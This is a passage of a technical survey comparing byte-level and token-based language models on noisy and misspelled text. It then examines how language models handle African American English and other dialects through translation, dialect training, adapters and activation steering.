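H-Net needs no separate model to find the boundaries, because it learns them along with everything else. Its first network produces a vector for each byte, and H-Net compares transformed versions of neighbouring vectors:

boundary score = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

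A score of at least 0.5 starts a new patch. If the similarity is 0.8, the score is 0.1, so the patch continues. A two-stage H-Net groups the patches again, which brings the average patch length to about 7 bytes.

Patches bring back some of the tokenizer's weakness. A typo makes the following letters harder to predict, so BLT probably starts extra patches inside a misspelled word. BLT also looks up a learned vector for every run of three to eight bytes, and a typo changes many of these runs. "Doctor" contains four runs of three letters, but only "doc" and "oct" remain in "doctro". Altıntaş and colleagues call this kind of grouping a learned form of tokenization. But BLT still receives the individual letters, unlike a token model.

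### BLT on noisy text

Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter BLT and a token model of the same size on the same data. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 16 times as much text. These are the scores on HellaSwag:

| Text | Tokens, same data as BLT | BLT | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Capitals with a space after every letter | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
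| 10% of characters removed | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random mixture of capitals and small letters | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Published average of the noisy versions | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

(BLT's five noisy scores actually average 65.1, so either the average or one of the scores contains an error.)

With equal training data, BLT, which reads bytes, was more robust than the token model. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy was 16.3 points for BLT and 22.2 for the token model, a 27% reduction, and BLT's clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Llama 3.1, which reads tokens but was trained on 16 times the data, reduced the gap by 26%. More training text therefore improved robustness about as much as the change of architecture did, although Llama 3.1's text also differed in content. The comparison did not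 include a BLT model trained on that much data, which would show whether the two benefits add up.

Few people make errors like the ones in this test. Of the five changes, removing characters is the closest to ordinary typing errors, and BLT's advantage there was small. Its accuracy fell by 22.4 points, compared with 25.3 for the token model trained on the same data, so reading bytes avoided only 11% of the loss. The test also removed one character in ten, which is much more damage than most messages contain.

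The scores also partly measure how well a model predicts garbled writing, which an assistant should never have to produce. Pagnoni and colleagues applied the noise to the opening text, to the possible continuations, or to both, and averaged the three results, but a user's typos affect only the text that the assistant reads.

Reading bytes helped far more on spelling tasks than on noisy text. On CUTE, a test that includes spelling words out and swapping letters, BLT scored 54.1, the token model trained on the same data scored 27.5, and Llama 3.1 scored 20.0. Llama 3.1 scored 0 on questions with two options, where guessing would get half right, so some of its zeros must come from the form of its answers. Still, Llama 3.1 is poor at manipulating letters, and it matched BLT on noisy HellaSwag. A good result on spelling tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can cope with typos.

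### H-Net with equal data and computation

Hwang and colleagues matched their models more closely. All were trained on the same educational web pages, about 100 billion tokens, with no noisy text added, and used nearly the same amount of computation per byte. The larger pair was a token model with 1.3 billion parameters and a two-stage H-Net with 1.6 billion. The noise was the same as in BLT's test.

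| HellaSwag | Token model | H-Net, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Capitals with spaces | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| 10% of characters removed | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Mixed capitals and small letters | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Repeated characters | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| All capitals | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Average of the noisy versions | 32.3 | 40.9 |

H-Net closed 17% of the gap, and its accuracy on clean text was 4.2 points higher. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the two tests that changed only capitalisation. On text in all capitals, the token model lost 15 points and H-Net lost half a point. Both models lost about 27 points when characters were removed.

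Capitalisation is also the easiest of these problems to fix without a new model. A developer can convert a message to lowercase before tokenizing it. This loses some information, such as the difference between "US" and "us", but takes almost no computation.

Comparing the drops in percentage points slightly understates H-Net's advantage, because guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and the token model was already close to that. With characters removed, the token model kept 17% of its accuracy above the guessing level and H-Net kept 26%. The same calculation for BLT's test gives 53% for the token model and 60% for BLT. Reading bytes seems to help with missing letters, but it doesn't recover most of the lost accuracy.

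### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and sources of text. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. One reads raw bytes, using ByT5's encoding but not its architecture. The others use tokenizers from models such as GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2.

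The main test starts from 40 easy questions in five languages, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers then altered. Each result is a relative drop, the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on the original questions, so lower is better. TokenMonster is an independent tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Change to the questions | Bytes | TokenMonster | Average of all 14 |
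|---|---|---|---|
| English spelling mistakes | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| English grammar mistakes | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| English typos, such as "doctro" | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| English wrong keys | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Typing and scanning noise, five languages | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All changes, including scientific notation and decorative letters | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The byte-level model's score dropped by 0.04 on English spelling and grammar mistakes, the smallest drop of the 14 models. On English typos and wrong keys, where the theory predicts the clearest benefit, it was no better than average. The English part of the benchmark has about 28 questions for each kind of change, so a single answer moves a score by 3 or 4 percentage points, and the test can't distinguish a drop of 0.17 from one of 0.15.

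The byte-level model also trained on less text. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but this model's tokens are single bytes, so its training text came to about 100 gigabytes, compared with 216 to 477 for the others. This may explain part of its lower accuracy on clean text, 0.80 compared with an average of 0.84. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text and found little change in robustness, but they did not include the byte-level model.

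TokenMonster had the smallest overall drop, although its vocabulary is small and comes only from English. Most tokenizers work through a text in one direction or apply merges in a fixed order, while TokenMonster looks ahead and revises its choices. It also avoids having several tokens for one word, such as the separate tokens many tokenizers have for "hello" with and without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness, though they didn't test it separately.

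TokenMonster's lead looks smaller when measured by the share of correct answers. It had the lowest clean accuracy, 0.76, and a relative drop of 0.17 leaves about 0.63. The same rough calculation gives 0.62 for bytes, 0.64 for the Llama-3.2 tokenizer and 0.67 for XGLM's. A user with a misspelled question would hardly notice the difference between TokenMonster, bytes and the Llama-3.2 tokenizer.

Size and training seem to matter more than the tokenizer for English typing errors. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 version at three sizes, the drop from English noise was 0.20 at 300 million parameters, 0.15 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 7 billion. Among the 14 tokenizers at a fixed size, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. Google's Gemma-2-2B, which was trained on far more text than the test model with the same tokenizer, had a drop of 0.02 instead of 0.16. The results for decorative letters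 do fit the researchers' conclusion that the tokenizer is the dominant influence on robustness.

### Converting a token model to bytes

Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch takes as much compute as training any other large model, but converting an existing one takes much less. Pagnoni and colleagues started BLT's main network from the weights of Llama 3.1 and trained on another 220 billion tokens. The result was much better than a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of text, but worse than the original Llama. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 64.4% to 57.4%, and accuracy on one set of school science questions fell by 17 points.

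Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, had more success. They converted Olmo 3 7B, an open token model, in two stages:

1. They froze the main network and trained new byte-reading and byte-writing parts to reproduce what the token model would do, using 9.8 billion tokens of text.
2. They trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens so that it could learn to use the letters.

The second stage took less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

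This worked better when Bolmo's boundary finder could read one byte ahead while dividing a prompt into patches. BLT and H-Net decide whether to place a boundary before reading the next byte, but a tokenizer can look further ahead. In "the flowerbed", for example, the bytes up to the "r" fit both "flowers" and "flowerbed". Reading one extra byte was enough for Bolmo to match the tokenizer's boundaries more than 99% of the time.

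| Type of test | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Open questions | 72.4 | 70.9 |
| Letters and spelling | 56.0 | 75.1 |

Scores on clean text fell by less than 2 points on most types of test, but by 6.4 on mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of these losses to the extra training, which also affected a token version of Olmo 3 trained on the same text.

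Bolmo's large gain on letters and spelling comes mainly from spelling exercises in the training data. Edman and Fraser (2026) report CUTE scores of 78.6 for Bolmo and 72.9 for its token counterpart in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. The original Olmo 3 scored 56.9. If the counterpart is the version that had the same extra training, the exercises account for about three-quarters of the improvement and reading bytes accounts for the rest.

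An assistant also needs instruction tuning, which Bolmo can get from a token model without further training. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, calculated how its weights differed from the base model's, and added the differences to Bolmo's main network. This raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, the test of explicit constraints, from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-tuned token model.

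Whether conversion makes a model more robust to typos is doubtful. Altıntaş and colleagues ran the English part of their benchmark on several released models:

| Model | Reads | Relative drop from English noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Tokens | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Tokens | 0.02 |
| BLT-1B | Bytes | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tokens | 0.08 |
| Bolmo-7B | Bytes | 0.11 |
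| Bolmo-1B | Bytes | 0.23 |

(A negative drop means that the model did slightly better on the noisy questions.)

These models differ in size, data and much else, and the comparison leaves out the original Olmo models, so it can't isolate the effect of the conversion. But choosing a byte-level model doesn't guarantee robustness, since Bolmo-7B lost more than Llama-3.1-8B, and Bolmo-1B lost more than any of the 14 models trained for the tokenizer experiment.

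### How much of the model should see bytes

Edman and Fraser asked whether patches limit byte-level models. They trained small models from scratch, with 12 or 24 layers, and varied which layers processed single bytes and which processed whole words. They then taught the models CUTE's letter tasks by mixing a small share of examples into ordinary text. Speeds in this table are relative to the pure byte-level model.

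| 24-layer model | CUTE score | Training speed | Answering speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 55.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byte and word layers alternating, 18 of them word layers | 44.3 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Most like BLT and Bolmo, with 18 word layers grouped together | 17.8 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Tokens | 33.1 | 3.21 | 3.62 |

The arrangement most like BLT and Bolmo did worse than the token model. Alternating the layers gave a much better result at the same speed, though that was still only about half the token model's speed. Edman and Fraser found that attention matters most in the 12-layer models. When trained only on the letter tasks, a mostly word-level model scored 64.0 if its attention still worked on bytes, and 1.4 if only its other layers did.

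All of this concerns tasks such as inserting a letter into a word. Llama 3.1's results show that skill at these tasks and robustness to noise don't always go together, so alternating layers might not help with typos. Edman and Fraser's largest models also had only about 400 million parameters and 4 billion words of main training text.

### Between tokens and bytes

A developer can also keep the tokenizer and train the model to handle words split in unusual ways. One method, BPE dropout, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges during training, so "doctor" is sometimes whole and sometimes in two or more parts, while the right answer stays the same. The training sequences become longer, but the finished model uses the ordinary tokenizer and answers as fast as before.

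Altıntaş and colleagues propose more research on methods of this kind but trained none of their models that way. The benefit would probably be modest, because instruction-tuned models can already read many unusual splits, as Zheng and colleagues found, and because the training doesn't cover misspellings. Every word still has all its letters in the right order, so learning to recognise "doct" and "or" doesn't teach the model what "doctro" means. Adding real misspellings to the training data would cover both unusual splits and typos, but would require a larger fine-tuning run. Models that handle unusual splits less well, such as OLMo-2-7B, could benefit more.

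A method by Phan and colleagues (2025) calculates the probability of each next byte from a token model's own predictions, without any training. When Altıntaş and colleagues tried it on their Gemma-2 version, the overall relative drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17. But clean accuracy also fell, from 0.86 to 0.65, so the model probably answered fewer altered questions correctly. The drop from English noise stayed at 0.16. Evaluating 40 examples also took several hours instead of a few minutes.

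### Training cost, speed and clean accuracy

Each row below compares a byte-level model with the token model closest to it. The clean scores are averages over different benchmarks, so they can't be compared between rows. The averages for the converted BLT and Bolmo are calculated from published results, and the Bolmo averages leave out tests of letters and spelling.

| Design | Training | Running cost | Clean score, tokens → bytes |
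|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, 8B | From scratch, 4.5 trillion bytes | At least as many main-network steps as tokens | 60.0 → 61.1 |
| BLT from Llama 3.1 | 220 billion more tokens | Not measured separately | 64.4 → 57.4 |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6B | From scratch, about 100 billion tokens of text | Same computation per byte as tokens | 55.5 → 58.2 |
| Plain bytes, 1B (Altıntaş and colleagues) | From scratch, 100 billion bytes | A full step for every byte | 84 (average of 14 models) → 80 |
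| Bolmo, 7B | 49 billion more tokens | Slower than Olmo 3 at ordinary patch lengths | 62.2 → 60.4 |
| Plain bytes, 12 layers (Edman and Fraser) | From scratch, 1 billion words | 2.8 times slower than tokens | 42.4 → 41.2 |

BLT's best-known reduction in computation doesn't apply to the version in the noise test. Pagnoni and colleagues calculate that patches of 8 bytes would cut the computation for answering by nearly half, but the version in the noise test was trained with patches of about 4.5 bytes. For testing, they lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved accuracy but added steps. A version with patches of 6 bytes needed less computation to run but averaged 58.0 on the clean benchmarks, 2 points below the token model.

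The amount of computation a model uses can also be a poor guide to the delay a user notices, because software and chips handle some operations much faster than others and most existing software is designed for token models. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore recommend timing the models directly. They found that Bolmo 7B generated text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches averaged about 6.6 bytes or more, and that longer patches gradually lower accuracy. A developer therefore has to choose between matching the token model's speed and matching its accuracy.

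### Dialect and rephrasing

Reading bytes can help with a dialect only where the difficulty is in the spelling. "Buildin'" shares its first seven letters with "building", and a byte-level model receives those letters directly. "My doctor be working" contains only standard spellings, so a model that hasn't learned the grammar will misread "be working" whether it reads two tokens or ten bytes. In Yang's experiment, reading letter by letter did not remove the gap for African American English (AAE).

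The tokenizer experiment supports the same conclusion. Altıntaş and colleagues tested dialects of Farsi, Turkish and Italian, but no English dialects. The byte-level model's relative drops were 0.29, 0.15 and 0.15, compared with averages of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.12 across all 14 models. On old English spellings such as "capitall" and "Japane", which change only the letters in a word, its drop was 0.06, compared with an average of 0.20.

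BLT translated into English better than a token model trained on the same data, but its largest gains were for languages in non-Latin scripts. Across 27 languages, BLT averaged 14.0 on a score that measures overlap with a human translation, and the token model averaged 12.1. For Bengali, BLT scored 12.7 and the token model 4.7. For less common languages in Latin letters, the gain was at most 2.4 points. Cape Verdean Creole, which grew largely out of Portuguese and is perhaps the closest case to a dialect, went from 20.3 to 20.9. AAE also uses Latin letters and mostly familiar words, so it probably has little to gain.

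There is even less reason to expect bytes to help with rephrasing, because reading letters doesn't explain why a model would understand a different choice of correctly spelled words. In the tokenizer experiment, the byte-level model lost 0.02 when English questions used an equivalent expression, compared with an average of 0.08, but that difference is only about two questions.

### Byte-level models in use

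Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that byte-level models had not come into wide use and that all leading language models still relied on tokens. They attributed this to companies continually improving the data and training of token models, which means a team that builds a byte-level model from scratch has to repeat all of that work to keep up. In 2026, Edman and Fraser named BLT and Bolmo, both research models, as the leading byte-level models.

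Users of commercial assistants therefore can't apply this remedy. Developers who run open models can try Bolmo, but should first test it against a recent token model of similar size on real misspelled messages. Several token models already lose less than Bolmo does, and switching to one requires no conversion.

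## Translating dialect into standard English or adapting the model to it

When a model hasn't learned the grammar of African American English (AAE), a developer can translate messages into standard English first or change the model so that it handles them as written. Either approach can narrow the accuracy gap between AAE and standard English, but it can also override the user's way of speaking.

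### What dialect erasure takes away

Dialect erasure means replacing someone's dialect with the standard variety so that meaning, voice or choice is lost.

A translation loses meaning when it merges phrases that mean different things in the dialect. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. If a translator turns both into "he is working", an assistant can't tell whether this is a bad time to call him.

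Keeping the user's voice matters when they will send or publish the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* quotes a real tweet whose writer describes their timeline as "bull ish bull ish n more bull ish". One of the models tested preferred the standard English continuation, "nonsense, nonsense, and more nonsense", which keeps the meaning but no longer sounds like the writer. The paper cites research by Basoah and colleagues (2025) in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

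*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) describes three people asking about a late parcel in Indian, Northern British and Australian English. A current assistant understands all three and replies to each in standard American English. Not everyone wants a reply in their own dialect, but Painter and colleagues argue that people should have the option.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect resources with AI, points out that language models favor frequent forms, which usually belong to prestige varieties. An assistant asked to "improve" a paragraph may therefore remove its dialect even without an instruction to standardize it.

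What a user can lose depends on where the standard English appears:

| Where the assistant uses standard English | Does the user see it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In a private translation, made only to understand the message | No | Lost meaning |
| In edits or continuations of the user's text | Yes | Lost voice |
| In its own replies | Yes | Lost choice |

A hidden translation can change the meaning of a user's message, but it doesn't alter the user's text. The privacy-policy agents described earlier, for example, decide whether a passage answers a question, so they never return a rewritten message to the user. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore goes too far in criticizing translation systems like these for erasing the dialect altogether.

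### Where the disadvantage enters

Yang looked for the source of the accuracy gap at each stage from tokenization to the final answer. The number of tokens did not explain the gap well. The table compares standard English passages with versions that the Multi-VALUE program converted into five dialects. The last column divides the perplexity of the dialect version by that of the original, so 2 means that tokens were twice as hard for the model to predict.

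| Dialect | Tokens, compared with standard English | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | More | 2.10 |
| AAE | More | 3.13 |
| Chicano English | More | 1.46 |
| Indian English | Fewer | 3.99 |
| Singapore English | Fewer | 4.92 |

Text in Indian and Singapore English takes no more tokens than standard English, probably because the conversion rules drop some small words. Yet these dialects were the hardest for models to predict, and gpt-5.6-terra lost accuracy on both in the email test described earlier. A developer who checks only token counts would miss these problems.

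How well token counts predict a model's performance depends on the task. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, compared token counts across languages and dialects in several scripts. Models tended to do worse at finding an answer in a passage when the language or dialect needed more tokens than English. But when the task was to name the dialect, the two better models did better on varieties with more tokens, perhaps because the extra tokens preserved spellings that distinguish the dialect.

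Yang next found that ReDial's AAE problems were harder for nine pretrained models to predict than the standard ones, with perplexity about 1.75 times as high. Yang also compared the gradients, the weight changes that training on each text would cause. The gradients for the standard and AAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

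Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text, but the comparison doesn't quite show that. The gradients come from predicting the words of the problem rather than its answer, and learning to predict "gon" naturally changes different weights from learning to predict "going to". Deleting 15% of the letters gave nearly the same similarity as AAE, 0.36. Yang also trained no models, so the study can't show when in training the disadvantage arises.

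The models' answers give firmer evidence. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of Yang's version of ReDial in standard English and 88.0% in AAE. In a separate comparison on smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while none of the other changes, including random character damage, lowered it by more than 1.23. Yet AAE altered the models' final internal states less than most of those changes did, so developers can't rely on similar internal states as a sign of equal understanding.

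### Bias in reward models

After pretraining, developers often train an assistant to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model is biased against a dialect, the assistant can learn the same bias.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested whether reward models judge text in AAE less accurately than text in standard English. According to Painter and colleagues, it found that these models steer replies towards standard English. That could happen even if everyone who supplied training judgements was fair to AAE, because the reward model has to generalize from examples that contain little of it.

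Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each scored the same correct answer twice, once after the standard English version of a problem and once after the AAE version. Eight of the ten showed a statistically significant preference, but the direction varied. Averaged over the ten, the differences were small, with answers to coding problems scoring higher in standard English and answers to logic and planning problems scoring slightly higher in AAE.

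These results are compatible, since a reward model can push replies towards standard English without consistently marking down people who ask in AAE. Developers can't expect this stage of training to repair a gap left by pretraining. Testing single words won't reveal the problem, because Yang's reward models generally gave higher scores to words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", than to words found only in the standard ones.

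### Different explanations for the same question

Models can give two users the same answer but unequal help in understanding it. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models academic questions in standard English and AAE, then compared the explanations, which were all in standard English. Explanations for AAE questions scored 5 to 11 points higher on a 100-point scale of reading ease based on sentence and word length. With GPT-4, the score rose from 40.5 to 48.5, which is still fairly difficult to read. Across the models, explanations for AAE questions also contained more tentative words and fewer words expressing certainty.

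Simpler writing is not always worse, and a reading-ease score doesn't measure whether an explanation left out a step. The problem is that a student who writes in African American English may get a less precise explanation of the same chemistry without asking for one, and have no way of knowing.

When the researchers asked 100 questions ten times each, GPT-4's answers also varied more in AAE, and it averaged 76% correct, compared with 88% in standard English. Some of this accuracy gap may come from faulty conversions, because a language model had converted the questions into AAE, and only 93.7% kept their meaning when the researchers converted them back.

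Better prompts helped without translation. One prompt told the model, among other things, to answer as an expert teacher and to recognize dialect. With it, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8% on AAE questions and from 82.5% to 83.6% on standard ones, which closed 55% of the gap. The difference in reading ease fell from 8.0 points to 2.5. The tests used older models and artificial AAE, but the method needs only a longer prompt, so developers should try it before building a translator.

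One of the other prompts supplied cultural context such as racial information. This is riskier for a real assistant, which would have to guess the user's race from their grammar.

### The case for and against translation

A translator works with any commercial assistant and can be in use within days. A training project that might finish next year can't help someone who needs to understand an eviction notice this week. If translation were perfect, the assistant would also receive the same text from everyone, so it couldn't simplify its explanations for AAE speakers or judge them by their grammar. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models show negative stereotypes of AAE speakers that affect judgements about employability and criminality.

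A translator can misread African American English (AAE) just as the assistant can. Asking models to restate ReDial's AAE problems in standard English still left a performance gap between the AAE and standard English versions.

A strong assistant also has little to gain from translation. Even a flawless translation would have raised GPT-5.5's score on ReDial by only 3.1 points. If a translator changed the meaning of 6% of messages, about the rate in Zhou, Wan and colleagues' conversion check, and half of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, the losses would roughly cancel that gain. A current translator should do better than that check, which involved two conversions and an older model. But its error rate has to be very low, and the user can't see the errors.

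Translation can also raise average scores enough that developers no longer feel pressure to fix the underlying model, which still fails whenever a message in dialect bypasses the translator.

On balance, a hidden translation is a reasonable stopgap if AAE speakers have checked it and the assistant also sees the original message. It is a bad basis for editing, because an assistant that edits the translation and returns the result erases the writer's voice, even if every fact is right.

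### Training on dialect

The direct alternative is to train the model on more dialect. Painter and colleagues continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which covers 18 varieties including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then instruction-tuned the models in the ordinary way. The table shows scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which uses rules to convert GLUE's inputs into AAE.

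| Model | Standard English, before → after | AAE, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap shrank for every model, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mostly because it did worse in standard English, and Gemma's shrank entirely for that reason. Qwen's gain is hard to attribute to the dialect texts, because its AAE score fell to 50.3 after training on them and rose only with the instruction tuning. Qwen also ended up better on AAE than on the originals, which suggests that some of the gain has little to do with dialect.

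On sentiment tasks in British, Indian and Australian English, Qwen's score rose from 86.1 to 90.2, while the other two models' scores fell by 2 to 3 points. The corpus is mostly formal or semi-formal writing and speech, which may explain why adapting models to it gives uneven results on other kinds of text.

Developers can also train on altered standard English when they have no dialect text. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) continued pretraining models this way and tested them on dialects of three languages. Performance improved in 43 of 45 comparisons, with little harm to the standard varieties. The method is therefore reliable, but this count doesn't measure how much it helps. Random letter changes and changes based on pronunciation tended to make the models' internal states for standard and dialect text more alike. Such changes should help most with dialects that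 differ in spelling. They can't teach a model what habitual "be" means. *We're Calling an Intervention* found that BERT needed far more examples to learn new meanings than new spellings.

Models can also misunderstand dialect when it is spoken. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, found that speech models built on more robust text models were themselves more robust. Training on dialect data and fine-tuning the part of the model that processes sound also helped. They define robustness as the score on dialect divided by the score on standard speech, so testers should check that a higher ratio doesn't come from a lower score on standard speech.

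### Dialect adapters

A dialect adapter is a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA, that a developer trains to handle one or more dialects. Standard English users can still get the original model, so their responses don't get worse as long as the system attaches the adapter only when it should.

The Multi-VALUE program can supply training data by converting standard English examples into dialect. Painter and colleagues describe two systems from 2023, TADA and HyperLoRA, that use adapters or similar low-rank components to make models understand dialect better. LoRDD, from 2025, adds a low-rank adapter to the kind of model that powers assistants, but for the narrow task of guessing the target word in conversations from a word game. None of the three is designed to produce replies in a dialect.

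Adapters trained on converted text learn the dialect as the converter produces it, so an adapter could handle rule-generated AAE perfectly and still leave most of the performance gap on AAE written by its speakers. A service with many adapters must also work out which one each user needs, and Painter and colleagues note that the cost rises with every variety the service adds.

### Steering the model towards AAE

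Activation steering changes the values inside a model while it runs, without changing its weights. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, applied it to six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with tweets from accounts that earlier work had linked to African American users. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into African American English (AAE), which produced 17,479 triplets. The back-translation helps to separate the effect of dialect from translation errors, because if a model's answer changes between the two AAE versions, something other than dialect caused the change. Three native speakers checked whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 triplets, and all three gave the same answer for 91.3% of them.

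The method has four steps:

1. Split each AAE and standard pair into a context and a continuation. Give the model both contexts and record its activations at the last token, layer by layer.
2. Subtract the standard activations from the AAE ones, average the differences over 7,000 pairs, and scale the result to length 1. This is the dialect direction, v.
3. Find the layers that matter. Blur the AAE features in 1,200 sentences by adding random noise to their token vectors, then restore the clean activations in one place at a time. Keep the four layers where restoring them does most to bring back a preference for AAE continuations.
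4. When the model runs, add the direction to its activations in those layers at every token.

The last step is:

h′ = h + β × w × v

Here h is the original activation, w is larger for layers that had more effect in step 3, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested the result on another 2,000. Setting β too high damages the model. At full strength, Phi-4's perplexity on standard text rose from 26.5 to 45.2, so the researchers used β = 0.6 for that model.

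In the main comparison, each model was given an AAE context and chose between an AAE continuation and a standard English one. The LoRA versions had been fine-tuned on continuations that matched the dialect of their contexts.

| Model | AAE chosen, unmodified | With LoRA | With steering | Rise in standard-English perplexity from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 4.5% |
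| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 1.3% |

Steering made the models choose AAE 18 to 24 points more often, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA. In standard contexts, the models chose the standard continuation at most 3 points less often than before. Steering increased perplexity most in Phi-3, though LoRA also raised Phi-3's perplexity by about 12%.

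These percentages depend heavily on how the test is built. When the researchers cut the sentences at their midpoint, Phi-4 without steering chose AAE 60% of the time instead of 40%. Halves from different versions fit together less well when cut this way, so the model avoided the mismatched half for grammatical reasons. All the methods in the table were tested with the same cuts, so the comparison between them is fair, but the researchers treat the choices only as supporting evidence.

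They rely more on a score based on probabilities. With S and A for the standard and AAE contexts, and s and a for the continuations, it simplifies to:

score = log [P(s | S) / P(a | S)] + log [P(s | A) / P(a | A)]

Steering lowered the average score by 7% to 21%, and LoRA by 3% to 10%. Steering still did better, but most of the preference for standard English remained with either method. A score of zero may not be the right goal, because people who write AAE also use standard spellings and spell the same word in several ways. Even a model that predicted their writing perfectly would often give one particular AAE spelling a lower probability than the standard one.

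Human judgments gave the clearest support for steering. The three native speakers, who belonged to the research team, compared continuations of 200 AAE contexts without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unmodified one in 9.8%. They also flagged 5.1% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the unmodified ones. So besides correcting AAE, unmodified models often imitate it poorly when they continue a text freely.

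### What steering does not establish

None of these measures shows whether a model answers AAE questions correctly. A model can continue a tweet convincingly and still misread a question about working hours.

The study also had the models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and measured how often the AAE and standard versions got the same label. Steering raised agreement by 4 to 14 points, to at most 86%. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a model that called every tweet neutral would score 100%. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B, often changed their label even between the two AAE versions of a tweet, which means much of their inconsistency came from something other than dialect.

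Steering changed accuracy on general-knowledge and maths questions by no more than 2.5 points. Those questions were in standard English, so the result suggests that steering does little harm there, but it doesn't show whether steering narrows the accuracy gap between dialect and standard English. Developers would need to test the method on ReDial before expecting better answers to dialect prompts.

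Steering adds no tokens and needs no training, but it requires access to the model's activations. It also makes a model more likely to write AAE. This suits autocomplete for someone who writes in AAE, but the same person may not want an assistant to reply in it.

### What speakers want

Sandoval and colleagues put that question to 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. The survey described seven situations, including personal and professional assistants, a customer-service chatbot, email and text-message autocomplete, and a teaching avatar. For each one, people could choose standard English always, AAE always, automatic matching, a switch between the two, or no preference as long as the system worked.

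Most participants favored either standard English or a switch between the two. They leaned towards standard English in formal settings, especially email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatically matching the user's dialect was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. An assistant would therefore go against many people's wishes if it started using AAE because the user did, or if it never offered AAE.

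Sandoval and colleagues also asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of interviews and social media posts, some written by people and some by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The raters didn't know which were which. On average, they didn't find the models' AAE mocking or offensive, and they rated it at least as coherent as the human text. The researchers conclude that the models' AAE is about as authentic as transcribed speech.

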